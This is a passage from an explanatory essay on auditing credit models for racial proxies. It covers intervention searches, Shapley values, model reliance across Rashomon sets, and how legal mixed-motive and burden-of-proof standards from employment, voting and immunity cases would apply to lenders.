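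A stronger argument against implementation invariance is that people expect decision-makers to give their reasons. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires American lenders to send refused applicants a notice of the reasons. For the applicant with both features, an accurate notice would name the postcode in case 4 and the low income in case 5. Under implementation invariance, both notices would have to be equally accurate for both models. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) proposes a test for proxies inside programs and accepts that two programs with the same behaviour can get different verdicts.

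The two sides are partly answering different questions. An auditor can learn how the lender treats applicants from the truth table alone, and implementation invariance is a reasonable requirement for that purpose, but it is the wrong one for finding out why the lender refused a particular person.

### Searching for the carriers that mattered

Step 2 takes only one run if the auditor has a complete list of carriers. Finding out which of them mattered can take far more runs, because *n* carriers have 2ⁿ subsets: 1,024 for ten carriers and more than a million for 20. He et al. tested all 16,384 subsets of 14 attention heads in GPT-2 small, but only after narrowing the candidates from 144 heads.

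Mueller suggests a greedy search as a compromise. The auditor tests a change to each carrier, keeps the change that moves the result most, and repeats with the remaining carriers. With 20 carriers, this takes at most 20 + 19 + … + 1 = 210 runs. The search works in case 1 if the auditor can see the score, which falls from 2 to 1 when the postcode changes. If the auditor can see only the decision, changing either carrier alone has no visible effect, so the auditor has no basis for choosing the first change.

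Working backwards avoids this problem. The auditor changes every carrier, confirms that the refusal disappears, and then restores the carriers one at a time. If restoring a carrier brings the refusal back, the auditor changes that carrier again and records that the change is needed. Otherwise, the auditor leaves it restored. This takes 21 runs for 20 carriers, and in case 1 it correctly finds both the postcode and the surname.

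The backward search finds only one set, but there may be others. Suppose a lender refuses anyone for whom at least two of three carriers point to the protected group, and for one applicant all three do. Changing any two reverses the refusal. If the auditor restores the postcode first, the applicant still gets the loan, so the auditor will report the other two carriers as the ones that mattered. Repeating the search in several random orders reveals the other sets.

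An auditor can also test random subsets, but their size matters. If ten carriers are each enough for a refusal, only changing all ten reverses it. When each carrier is included with probability ½, about one draw in 1,000 contains all ten. At a probability of 0.9, about one draw in three does. JuntaLearner starts with large sets for the same reason.

The number of interventions an auditor needs also depends on what the auditor wants to prove. He et al. tested claims about which attention heads were enough to carry an answer in seven language models. They needed between 32 and about 45,000 interventions to prove that some small set of heads was enough, because finding one such set proves the claim. Proving that no pair of heads was enough took between 100,000 and 300,000, because they had to rule out every pair.

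Small samples make such claims unreliable. The usual test estimates a circuit's success rate from a batch of prompts and checks whether it exceeds a threshold. When the best circuit's true rate was half a percentage point below the threshold, this test wrongly reported success 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

Changing many inputs together can also create unrealistic applicants. If an auditor changes the postcode and surname but not the bank branch, the file may describe someone who banks 2,000 miles from home. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that a model's score may drop just because the altered input is unlike its training data. Copying all the carriers from one real applicant at least keeps them consistent with one another. As a control, the auditor can copy them from an applicant of the same race. If that changes the decision as often as copying from an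 applicant of a different race, the cause may be the unusual combination of inputs.

A carrier missing from the list is a worse problem, because it makes case 1 look like case 3. The auditor changes everything on the list, the lender still refuses, and the low income seems to explain it. It helps to run the test again, changing the low income as well as the listed carriers. If the lender still refuses, some other input was enough by itself, and it may be an unlisted carrier. If the lender now lends, the auditor can rule out an unlisted carrier that was enough by itself for this applicant, unless the low income was acting as a proxy.

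Missing carriers may not be inputs that anyone would think to list. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* describes a decision tree trained on the Adult census data to predict income without using marital status. Relationship to the head of the household acted as a proxy for marital status, so the researchers removed that input and retrained the model. The new tree contained another proxy, a combination of being 31 or younger, being of a particular sex and having a capital loss below a certain amount.

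### How Shapley values divide the credit

Many auditors skip these searches and use *Shapley values*, which come from the theory of how to share the gains from cooperation. To calculate them, an auditor adds an applicant's features to a neutral starting file one at a time, records how much each one changes the output, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order. SHAP, a widely used technique for explaining models, estimates these values.

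In case 1, the postcode and surname can be added in two orders. Whichever is added first changes the decision and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of ½. This is better than the but-for test, which gives both features zero. *Feature Importance* (2023) notes the same contrast between Shapley values and a method that drops a feature and measures how much accuracy falls, since dropping one of two perfectly correlated features doesn't lower accuracy.

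But each duplicate gets less credit as the number of duplicates grows. *Explaining the Unexplained* (2024) derives that two perfectly correlated features each get half the credit. With ten duplicates, each gets a tenth. Suppose low income raises the probability of refusal by 20 percentage points, and race raises it by 60 points if at least one of ten carriers reveals it.

| Feature | Shapley value |
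|---|---|
| Low income | 20 points |
| Each of the ten carriers of race | 6 points |
| All ten carriers together | 60 points |

A report that ranks features individually lists low income first and ten minor features below it, even though race had three times the effect of low income.

Adding up the carriers' values works in this example, but not always. Suppose nine carriers and a low income are each enough for a refusal. Each of the ten features gets 1/10, so race appears to have 90% of the responsibility. With one carrier, as in case 3, it would appear to have 50%, even though the lender's reasons are the same and only the number of duplicates differs. The auditor can avoid this by treating all the carriers as a single feature before calculating, which gives race and low income ½ each however many carriers there are. This too requires a complete list of the carriers.

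Even then, the Shapley values don't show which kind of redundancy is present. Cases 3, 4 and 5 have the same values because they have the same truth table. The postcode and the surname also get ½ each when a refusal requires both, so the values don't distinguish two features that were each enough from two that were each necessary. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, which are 1 and 3. Their method gives all the credit to the input of 1, while Shapley values split it equally. The researchers call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

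*Feature Importance* points out that when features are correlated, a Shapley value can also be large for a feature that has no functional relationship with the outcome. Depending on the calculation, a carrier may therefore look less important than it is, or look important when it had no effect on the decision.

The division of credit can also change each time the lender retrains its model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of correlated features can have three properties together:

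- It is *faithful*, meaning that it matches what the model does.
- It is *stable*, meaning that it stays the same after retraining.
- It is *complete*, meaning that it ranks every pair of features.

If the postcode and the surname carry the same information, training can produce one good model that relies more on the postcode and another that relies more on the surname. Whichever feature a ranking puts first, it will be unfaithful to one of these models.

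The size of the effect depends on the type of model. Ridge regression splits weight evenly between duplicates, but boosted decision trees tend to rely more on whichever feature they happen to use first. Caraker and colleagues calculate that when two equally useful features have correlation ρ, one appears 1/(1 − ρ²) times as important as the other, or about 2.8 times at a correlation of 0.8. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public data sets, which they think is an underestimate. In a credit model, income could be the top reason for a refusal in about half of the training runs and the debt-to-income ratio in the other half.

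They conclude that using SHAP on one model to audit it for proxies is no more reliable than a coin flip, and recommend averaging over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties. This is good advice for someone studying what models trained on certain data tend to rely on. It is less helpful for explaining a past refusal, because only the deployed model made that decision. The explanation's faithfulness to that model matters more than its stability across retrained models.

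### How far equally good models could rely on race

Instead of averaging over retrained models, an auditor can ask how much they could possibly differ. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, begin with a measure for a single model *f*, which they call *model reliance*:

MR(*f*) = average error after scrambling an input / average error without scrambling

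Scrambling gives each applicant another applicant's value. A reliance of 1 means the model's error doesn't change, and a reliance of 2 means it doubles.

Next they collect every model of a given type whose average error is at most a small amount ε above that of a reference model. This is called the *Rashomon set*. *Model class reliance* is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance on the input within the set. If the lowest value is well above 1, every accurate model of that type relies on the input. If the highest is close to 1, none relies on it much.

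Redundancy widens the range of reliance. Suppose postcode and surname always agree, and losing their information would raise a model's error from 0.1 to 0.2. A model that uses only the postcode has a postcode reliance of 2, while an equally accurate model that uses only the surname has a postcode reliance of 1. The range for postcode therefore runs at least from 1 to 2, and the auditor learns very little from it. If the auditor scrambles the two inputs together, so that each applicant gets both values from the same other person, both models have a reliance of 2 on the pair. As with Shapley values, the auditor has to treat the carriers as a group.

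This method can give an auditor some information about a model that nobody outside the company can inspect. Fisher and colleagues applied it to COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. They used criminal records from Broward County, Florida, to study models that predicted people's COMPAS scores, and calculated how much the accurate ones could rely on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and their potential proxies were probably not the dominant factors in the scores. They state that this conclusion assumes at least one accurate model of the type they studied relies on these features as much as COMPAS does.

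Calculating the range is much easier for small decision trees than for complicated models, and Fisher and colleagues left it as an open problem for neural networks. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) presents an algorithm that lists every near-optimal tree, so an auditor can measure each one, or a sample if the list is too long. The results may still depend on the particular data, since *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) found that existing importance measures for such sets were unstable.

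In cases 3 to 5, a lawful reason that is also enough on its own to produce the decision lowers model reliance, as it lowered Datta and colleagues' influence score. The three cases have the same truth table, so they have the same model reliance.

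## Which legal standard applies, and who must prove it

An auditor who can only submit applications may have to report that a refusal belongs to "case 3, 4 or 5". A court must still rule for one side. Its ruling will depend on how large a part the law requires race to have played in the refusal, and on which side loses if nobody can show what part it played.

### Four standards for mixed motives

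American courts face the first question whenever someone acts for both a lawful and an unlawful reason. Verstein (2018), in *The Jurisprudence of Mixed Motives*, compared their answers in fields ranging from tax to jury selection. He worked out that more than a thousand standards are possible, but found that nearly every field uses one or more of the same four:

- *Sole motive:* the defendant loses only if the unlawful motive was the only one. Congress may not end convicts' social security benefits purely to add to their punishment, but even a small wish to save money makes the law valid.
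- *Primary motive:* the stronger motive decides the case. A taxpayer can deduct the cost of a trip that mixes business and leisure only if business was the main purpose.
- *But-for motive:* the defendant loses if they would have acted differently without the unlawful motive. A school district that fires a teacher partly for his political speech wins if it would have fired him anyway for making obscene gestures at students.
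- *Any motive:* the defendant loses if the unlawful motive played any part. A company may pay an agent to find tenants for its housing, but the payment is a crime if the company is also paying, even slightly, for patients whose treatment Medicare funds.

Courts sometimes apply different standards to the same conduct. For example, prosecutors may not exclude potential jurors because of race or sex. When a prosecutor had both a forbidden reason and a lawful one, most state courts apply the any-motive standard, while most federal courts apply the but-for standard. The Ninth Circuit uses a test that Verstein identifies as the primary-motive standard under another name.

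Verstein argues that these standards cannot be ranked on a single line from lenient to strict, as lawyers often try to do, because the result depends on the strengths of two motives. He gives a motive a strength of 1 if it was just enough to produce the action by itself. If the lawful motive has strength A and the unlawful one has strength B, the unlawful motive is a but-for cause when A is below 1 and A + B is above 1. It is the primary motive when B is greater than A.

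Two hypothetical employers show why the ranking fails. The first is close to firing a worker for dangerous mistakes, and a slight hostility to the worker's nationality is enough to make it go ahead. The second has two strong reasons to fire a worker, either of which would have been enough on its own.

| Employer | Lawful motive (A) | Unlawful motive (B) | Is B a but-for cause? | Is B the primary motive? |
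|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.95 | 0.1 | yes | no |
| Second | 2 | 3 | no | yes |

The first employer loses only under the but-for standard and the second only under the primary-motive standard, so neither standard is stricter than the other.

Katz (2018), in *A Rosetta Stone for Causation*, welcomes the second dimension because his own earlier scheme had only one and could not rank necessity against sufficiency. But he thinks Verstein has not justified treating motives as quantities, because the fact that some motives lead to action and others don't shows only whether each is sufficient, not how strong it is. Katz argues that the law nonetheless allows motives to have degrees. His objection has little force against a lending model that adds up points, since an auditor can read each factor's strength directly. It matters more for a neural network whose components interact.

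Even the Supreme Court has had trouble applying these standards. *Hunter v. Underwood* (1985) concerned a provision of Alabama's constitution that took the vote away from people convicted of certain crimes. Its drafters wanted to exclude Black voters, and the state argued that they also wanted to exclude poor white ones. The Court said it was applying a but-for standard and ruled against Alabama. But the answer under a but-for standard depends on whether the second motive would have been enough by itself, which the trial court had never determined. Verstein concludes that the Court either misapplied its standard or described it badly.

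### The standards applied to cases 3, 4 and 5

Verstein counts only conscious reasons as motives, so a lending model has none. We can still apply the legal standards by analogy if we treat each active component of the model as a motive.

| Standard | Case 3: both components act | Case 4: only the postcode component acts | Case 5: only the income component acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole | lender wins | lender loses | lender wins |
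| Primary | tie | lender loses | lender wins |
| But-for | lender wins | lender wins | lender wins |
| Any | lender loses | lender loses | lender wins |

The lender would probably also win if the motives were equally strong, because the primary-motive standard requires the unlawful motive to be the stronger one. Verstein notes that courts might treat exact ties differently.

His diagram of two strengths cannot represent a reserve component. In case 4 the income component is inactive, so A = 0 and B = 1, and his formula classifies the postcode as a but-for cause. But removing the postcode activates the income component, and the lender still refuses. If we instead define a motive's strength as what it would have done alone, low income and the postcode both have a strength of 1 in all three cases, so the diagram no longer distinguishes the cases. A court therefore also needs to know whether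 each reason operated.

Only the but-for standard gives the same result in all three cases, so it is the only one a court can apply here without evidence from inside the model. Verstein argues that at trial, a court applying the but-for standard only has to decide whether the lawful motive was enough, while a court applying the any-motive standard only has to decide whether the unlawful motive was present. A lender could defend itself under the but-for standard by showing that it refuses everyone with a low income. Under the any-motive standard, someone has to find out whether the postcode component was active.

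### How employment law divides the question

American employment law uses both standards, one after the other. The arrangement grew out of *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), in which Ann Hopkins sued an accounting firm for not making her a partner. Colleagues found her harsh and impatient with staff, which could be a lawful reason to turn her down. But the head of her department had told her to walk, talk and dress "more femininely", and another adviser had suggested charm school.

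By then, federal appeals courts had adopted five different approaches to such cases. Under the Supreme Court's lead opinion, sex played a part in a decision if the employer, asked at that moment for its reasons and answering truthfully, would have included the fact that the candidate was a woman. The employer could still escape liability by proving that it would have made the same decision anyway.

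Congress weakened the employer's "same decision" defence in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. An employee now establishes liability by proving that race, colour, religion, sex or national origin was a "motivating factor" in the decision. If the employer then proves that it would have made the same decision without that factor, the court cannot award damages or order the employer to hire, promote or reinstate anyone. It can still prohibit further discrimination and make the employer pay the employee's legal fees.

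If the same rules applied to lending, and the court knew how the model worked, the results would be as follows.

| Case | Did race play a part? | Would the lender have refused anyway? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | yes | no | liability, with damages |
| 3 and 4 | yes | yes | liability, without damages |
| 5 | no | yes | no liability |

This partly satisfies both sides of the earlier dispute about compensation, because in cases 3 and 4 the lender has broken the law but the applicant receives no money.

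The compromise covers only part of discrimination law. The Supreme Court held in *Gross* and *Nassar* that employees who allege age discrimination or retaliation must prove but-for causation from the start. Verstein says the same is true of people who sue under the statute that gives everyone an equal right to make contracts regardless of race. A loan is a contract, so a borrower who relies on that statute has more to prove than a job applicant covered by the compromise.

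### Criticisms of the compromise

Congress took the term "motivating factor" from the *Price Waterhouse* opinions, in which Katz counts more than twenty labels for causation, but never defined it in the Act. Nearly ten thousand federal opinions have used the term since. Bavli understandably complains that it gives juries nothing definite to work out.

Verstein thinks that, in practice, "motivating factor" clearly means any motive at all. If a motive had to reach a minimum size to count, a worker whose employer was at 0.95 before hostility added 0.1 would fail the supposedly easier motivating-factor test while passing the harder but-for test. Verstein also found no employment case in which the employer had an unlawful motive and won, unless the court was applying one of the other three standards.

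This reading is hard to apply to models, which may give some weight to almost every input. If any contribution counts, however small, the first stage will no longer separate lenders that discriminate from those that don't.

Another complaint is that employees can prove discrimination and receive nothing. Jurors who disagree may be tempted to compromise by finding that the employer discriminated but would have made the same decision anyway. The employee's lawyer then collects a fee while the employee gets no damages, so their interests at trial may differ. The risk of this outcome also gives employees less reason to sue.

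The second stage still relies on the but-for test, which Verstein (2018) considers inadequate for mixed motives. In *The Failure of Mixed Motives Jurisprudence*, he calls the test's wide acceptance the most important failure in this area of law. The test can make evidence of bias irrelevant. Once an employer has conceded bias and the only remaining question is whether it would have made the same decision anyway, a judge may exclude evidence of humiliating incidents and incriminating emails, because the issue is now how strong the lawful reason was.

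With a statistical model, the compromise also gives the harder task to the side with less evidence. The lender can prove the same-decision defence by changing every carrier of race and rerunning its model, if its list of carriers is complete. The applicant has to show that the postcode component acted, which no number of applications and replies can show in cases 3 to 5.

### *Callais*: the challenger must separate the causes

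Two Supreme Court decisions from other fields put nearly the whole burden of proof on one side. In the U.S. case *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the challengers bore it. About a third of Louisiana's people are Black, and one of the six districts in its 2022 congressional map had a Black majority. A federal judge held that the map probably violated section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, which protects racial groups' opportunity to elect the candidates they prefer. The state then drew a second majority-Black district, and other plaintiffs sued over its use of race.

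On 29 April 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 that the new map was unconstitutional and that section 2 had not required it. Justice Alito wrote for the majority that challengers under section 2 must "disentangle race from politics". Federal law does not stop a state from drawing districts to help a political party. The challengers lose if either race or party could explain the district lines.

Challengers can separate race from party by producing an alternative map with an additional majority-minority district. They may not use race as a criterion in drawing it. The map must also achieve all the state's lawful goals, including any partisan advantage it wanted, as well as the state's own map does. The challengers must also show that voters divide by race in a way that party loyalty doesn't explain.

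The majority gives several reasons:

- The Fifteenth Amendment prohibits only intentional racial discrimination in voting, so a law that enforces it should require at least a strong inference of intent.
- States have primary authority over their districts.
- Federal courts cannot hear complaints about partisan maps, and litigants could evade that limit by presenting a partisan complaint as a racial one.
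- Experts can now generate millions of maps by computer, so challengers can easily find a suitable alternative if one exists.

Justice Kagan's dissent argues that the required map often cannot exist because race and party are so closely linked. She imagines a state with a circular district in the middle that is 90% Black and votes Democratic, surrounded by five districts that are 90% white and vote Republican. The legislature cuts the circle into six slices and attaches each to a different new district. If the original districts had equal populations and the pieces are even, every new district is (90 + 5 × 10) / 6, or about 23%, Black, and Black voters can no longer elect the candidates they prefer.

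The state then says it wanted six safe Republican seats. Any map that restores the majority-Black district will have a Democratic seat, so no alternative map can meet the state's goal. Kagan similarly objects to controlling for party. When Black and white voters support different parties, the control removes the difference the challengers need to show.

She adds that Congress amended the Act in 1982 so that challengers would not have to prove intent, largely because states can nearly always give a non-racial reason. The majority denies requiring such proof and says a strong inference of intent is enough. In Kagan's example, though, it is hard to see how the challengers could show even that.

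The same problem would arise in lending if challengers had to produce an alternative model that predicted repayment as well as the lender's, without using race, and refused fewer Black applicants. The more closely the lender's lawful inputs track race, the less likely such a model is to exist. The lender would also win cases 3, 4 and 5, because low income could explain every refusal. In case 4 that explanation is false, but the challenger would need evidence from inside the model to refute it. Kagan complains that the majority leaves unclear whether direct evidence of a racial motive could replace the alternative map.

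The U.S. Supreme Court majority does describe one way to shift attention back to the state. It compares a state's goals to the settings of a map-drawing algorithm. If the algorithm produced many maps with majority-minority districts and the state had no legitimate reason for rejecting them all, the majority says, that would support a strong inference of racial motivation. By analogy, a lender would need to explain its choice if many equally accurate models had smaller racial gaps than the one it chose.

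### *Kastigar*: the holder must prove an independent source

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Kastigar v. United States* (1972) puts the burden of proof on the side that has the forbidden information. Prosecutors wanted witnesses to testify before a grand jury. The witnesses expected to incriminate themselves, so a judge ordered them to answer under a statute that barred prosecutors from using their testimony, or anything derived from it, against them.

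The witnesses still refused. They argued that only complete immunity from prosecution would protect them, because testimony can help a prosecutor in ways nobody can trace. It might give the prosecutor a lead or the name of another witness.

The Court upheld the statute and dealt with the tracing problem by placing the burden of proof on prosecutors. Once a defendant shows that they testified under immunity, the prosecutors must prove that all their evidence came from a legitimate source "wholly independent" of the testimony. Rebutting particular signs that the testimony influenced the case is not enough. The Court reasoned that defendants would then not have to depend on the prosecutors' good faith.

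Justice Douglas, in dissent, would have required complete immunity. This resembles the possession view, because the government could not have prosecuted the witnesses for those offences no matter how good its other evidence was. The majority instead prohibited *use* of the testimony, but required prosecutors to prove that they had not used it.

A lender under the same rule would have to prove that its refusal did not derive from race. It could do so in case 5 by showing that the postcode component was inactive, but it could not in case 4. Case 3 is less clear because low income was an independent and sufficient reason, but the model also used the postcode, and the statute in *Kastigar* prohibits any use of tainted evidence. A prosecutor could leave out that evidence and proceed with the rest. The nearest equivalent for the lender would be to reconsider the application with a model that has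 no carriers of race.

Prosecutors have to prove where their evidence actually came from, whereas an employer using the same-decision defence in employment law only has to prove what it would have done without the forbidden reason.

The table compares the three rules when the evidence cannot distinguish cases 3, 4 and 5.

| Rule | Who must prove what | Likely winner |
|---|---|---|
| *Callais* | The challenger must rule out the lawful explanation | lender |
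| 1991 Act | The employee must prove that the trait played a part; the employer must then prove the same-decision defence | lender, unless other evidence makes case 5 unlikely |
| *Kastigar* | The holder of the information must prove an independent source | applicant |

The second result needs qualifying because claimants in civil cases normally have to show only that their claim is more likely true than not. They would meet that standard if the three cases were equally likely, since the postcode would then have played a part with probability 2/3, but a court can't infer from the lender's replies to applications that the cases are equally likely.

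### Which rule suits a developer

When the defendant is a developer who controls both the model and its training data, the best argument for the *Kastigar* rule is that only the developer can obtain the decisive evidence. It can record which components were active for every refusal, and it can design the system to check lawful reasons before it reads anything that reveals race. If challengers bear the burden of proof, the developer has a reason to do neither. It would even benefit from adding lawful-looking inputs that correlate with race, because each one provides another possible explanation for a refusal.

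Much of the reasoning in *Callais* also doesn't apply to a private company, because a developer is not a state legislature and a rule about lending doesn't rest on the Fifteenth Amendment. The argument based on readily available computing power supports the opposite conclusion in lending. Map-drawing experts can work from public census and election data, but an applicant who wants to build an alternative lending model needs repayment records that the lender holds.

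The *Kastigar* rule, however, may require proof that no developer can provide. Proving that a large model did not use race means ruling out every route race could take through the model, which is much harder than finding one.

The "wholly independent" requirement is also hard to meet when lawful inputs carry some information about race. If income and race are correlated in the population, a developer cannot separate them the way prosecutors can keep a transcript from the people who prepare the case. Read strictly, the rule would leave the lender with no lawful reasons, as a strict possession rule does.

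The two situations also differ in fairness. The government in *Kastigar* had forced people to speak despite their right to stay silent, so it was reasonable to demand a great deal of it in return. Lenders, by contrast, have ordinary uses for an applicant's name and address. That only partly excuses the developer, because a lender can use an address to send letters without giving it to the model. The concern in *Callais* about disguised claims also applies here, since someone who objects to lending based on income could present that objection as a claim about race.

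Shifting the burden of proof in stages would avoid the worst problems of both rules. The challenger would first have to show that the model's inputs reveal race and that changing them reverses some applicants' refusals. The developer would then have to produce evidence from inside the model about the refusal in dispute. *Adler* similarly treated possession of inside information as strong but rebuttable evidence that a trader used it. This approach seems fairer than *Callais* because the challenger has to prove only what outsiders can find out. It also seems more realistic than *Kastigar*, provided that the developer can succeed without ruling out every conceivable way race could have affected the refusal. It would not help against a lender that bought a closed model it cannot inspect, unless the court could also require evidence from the developer.

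How much work this takes depends on the legal standard. Under the but-for standard, the developer in cases 3 to 5 could answer the claim by changing every carrier of race and running the model once more. Under the any-motive standard, the developer would have to show that no component carrying race contributed to the refusal, which in a large network could take longer than training the model.
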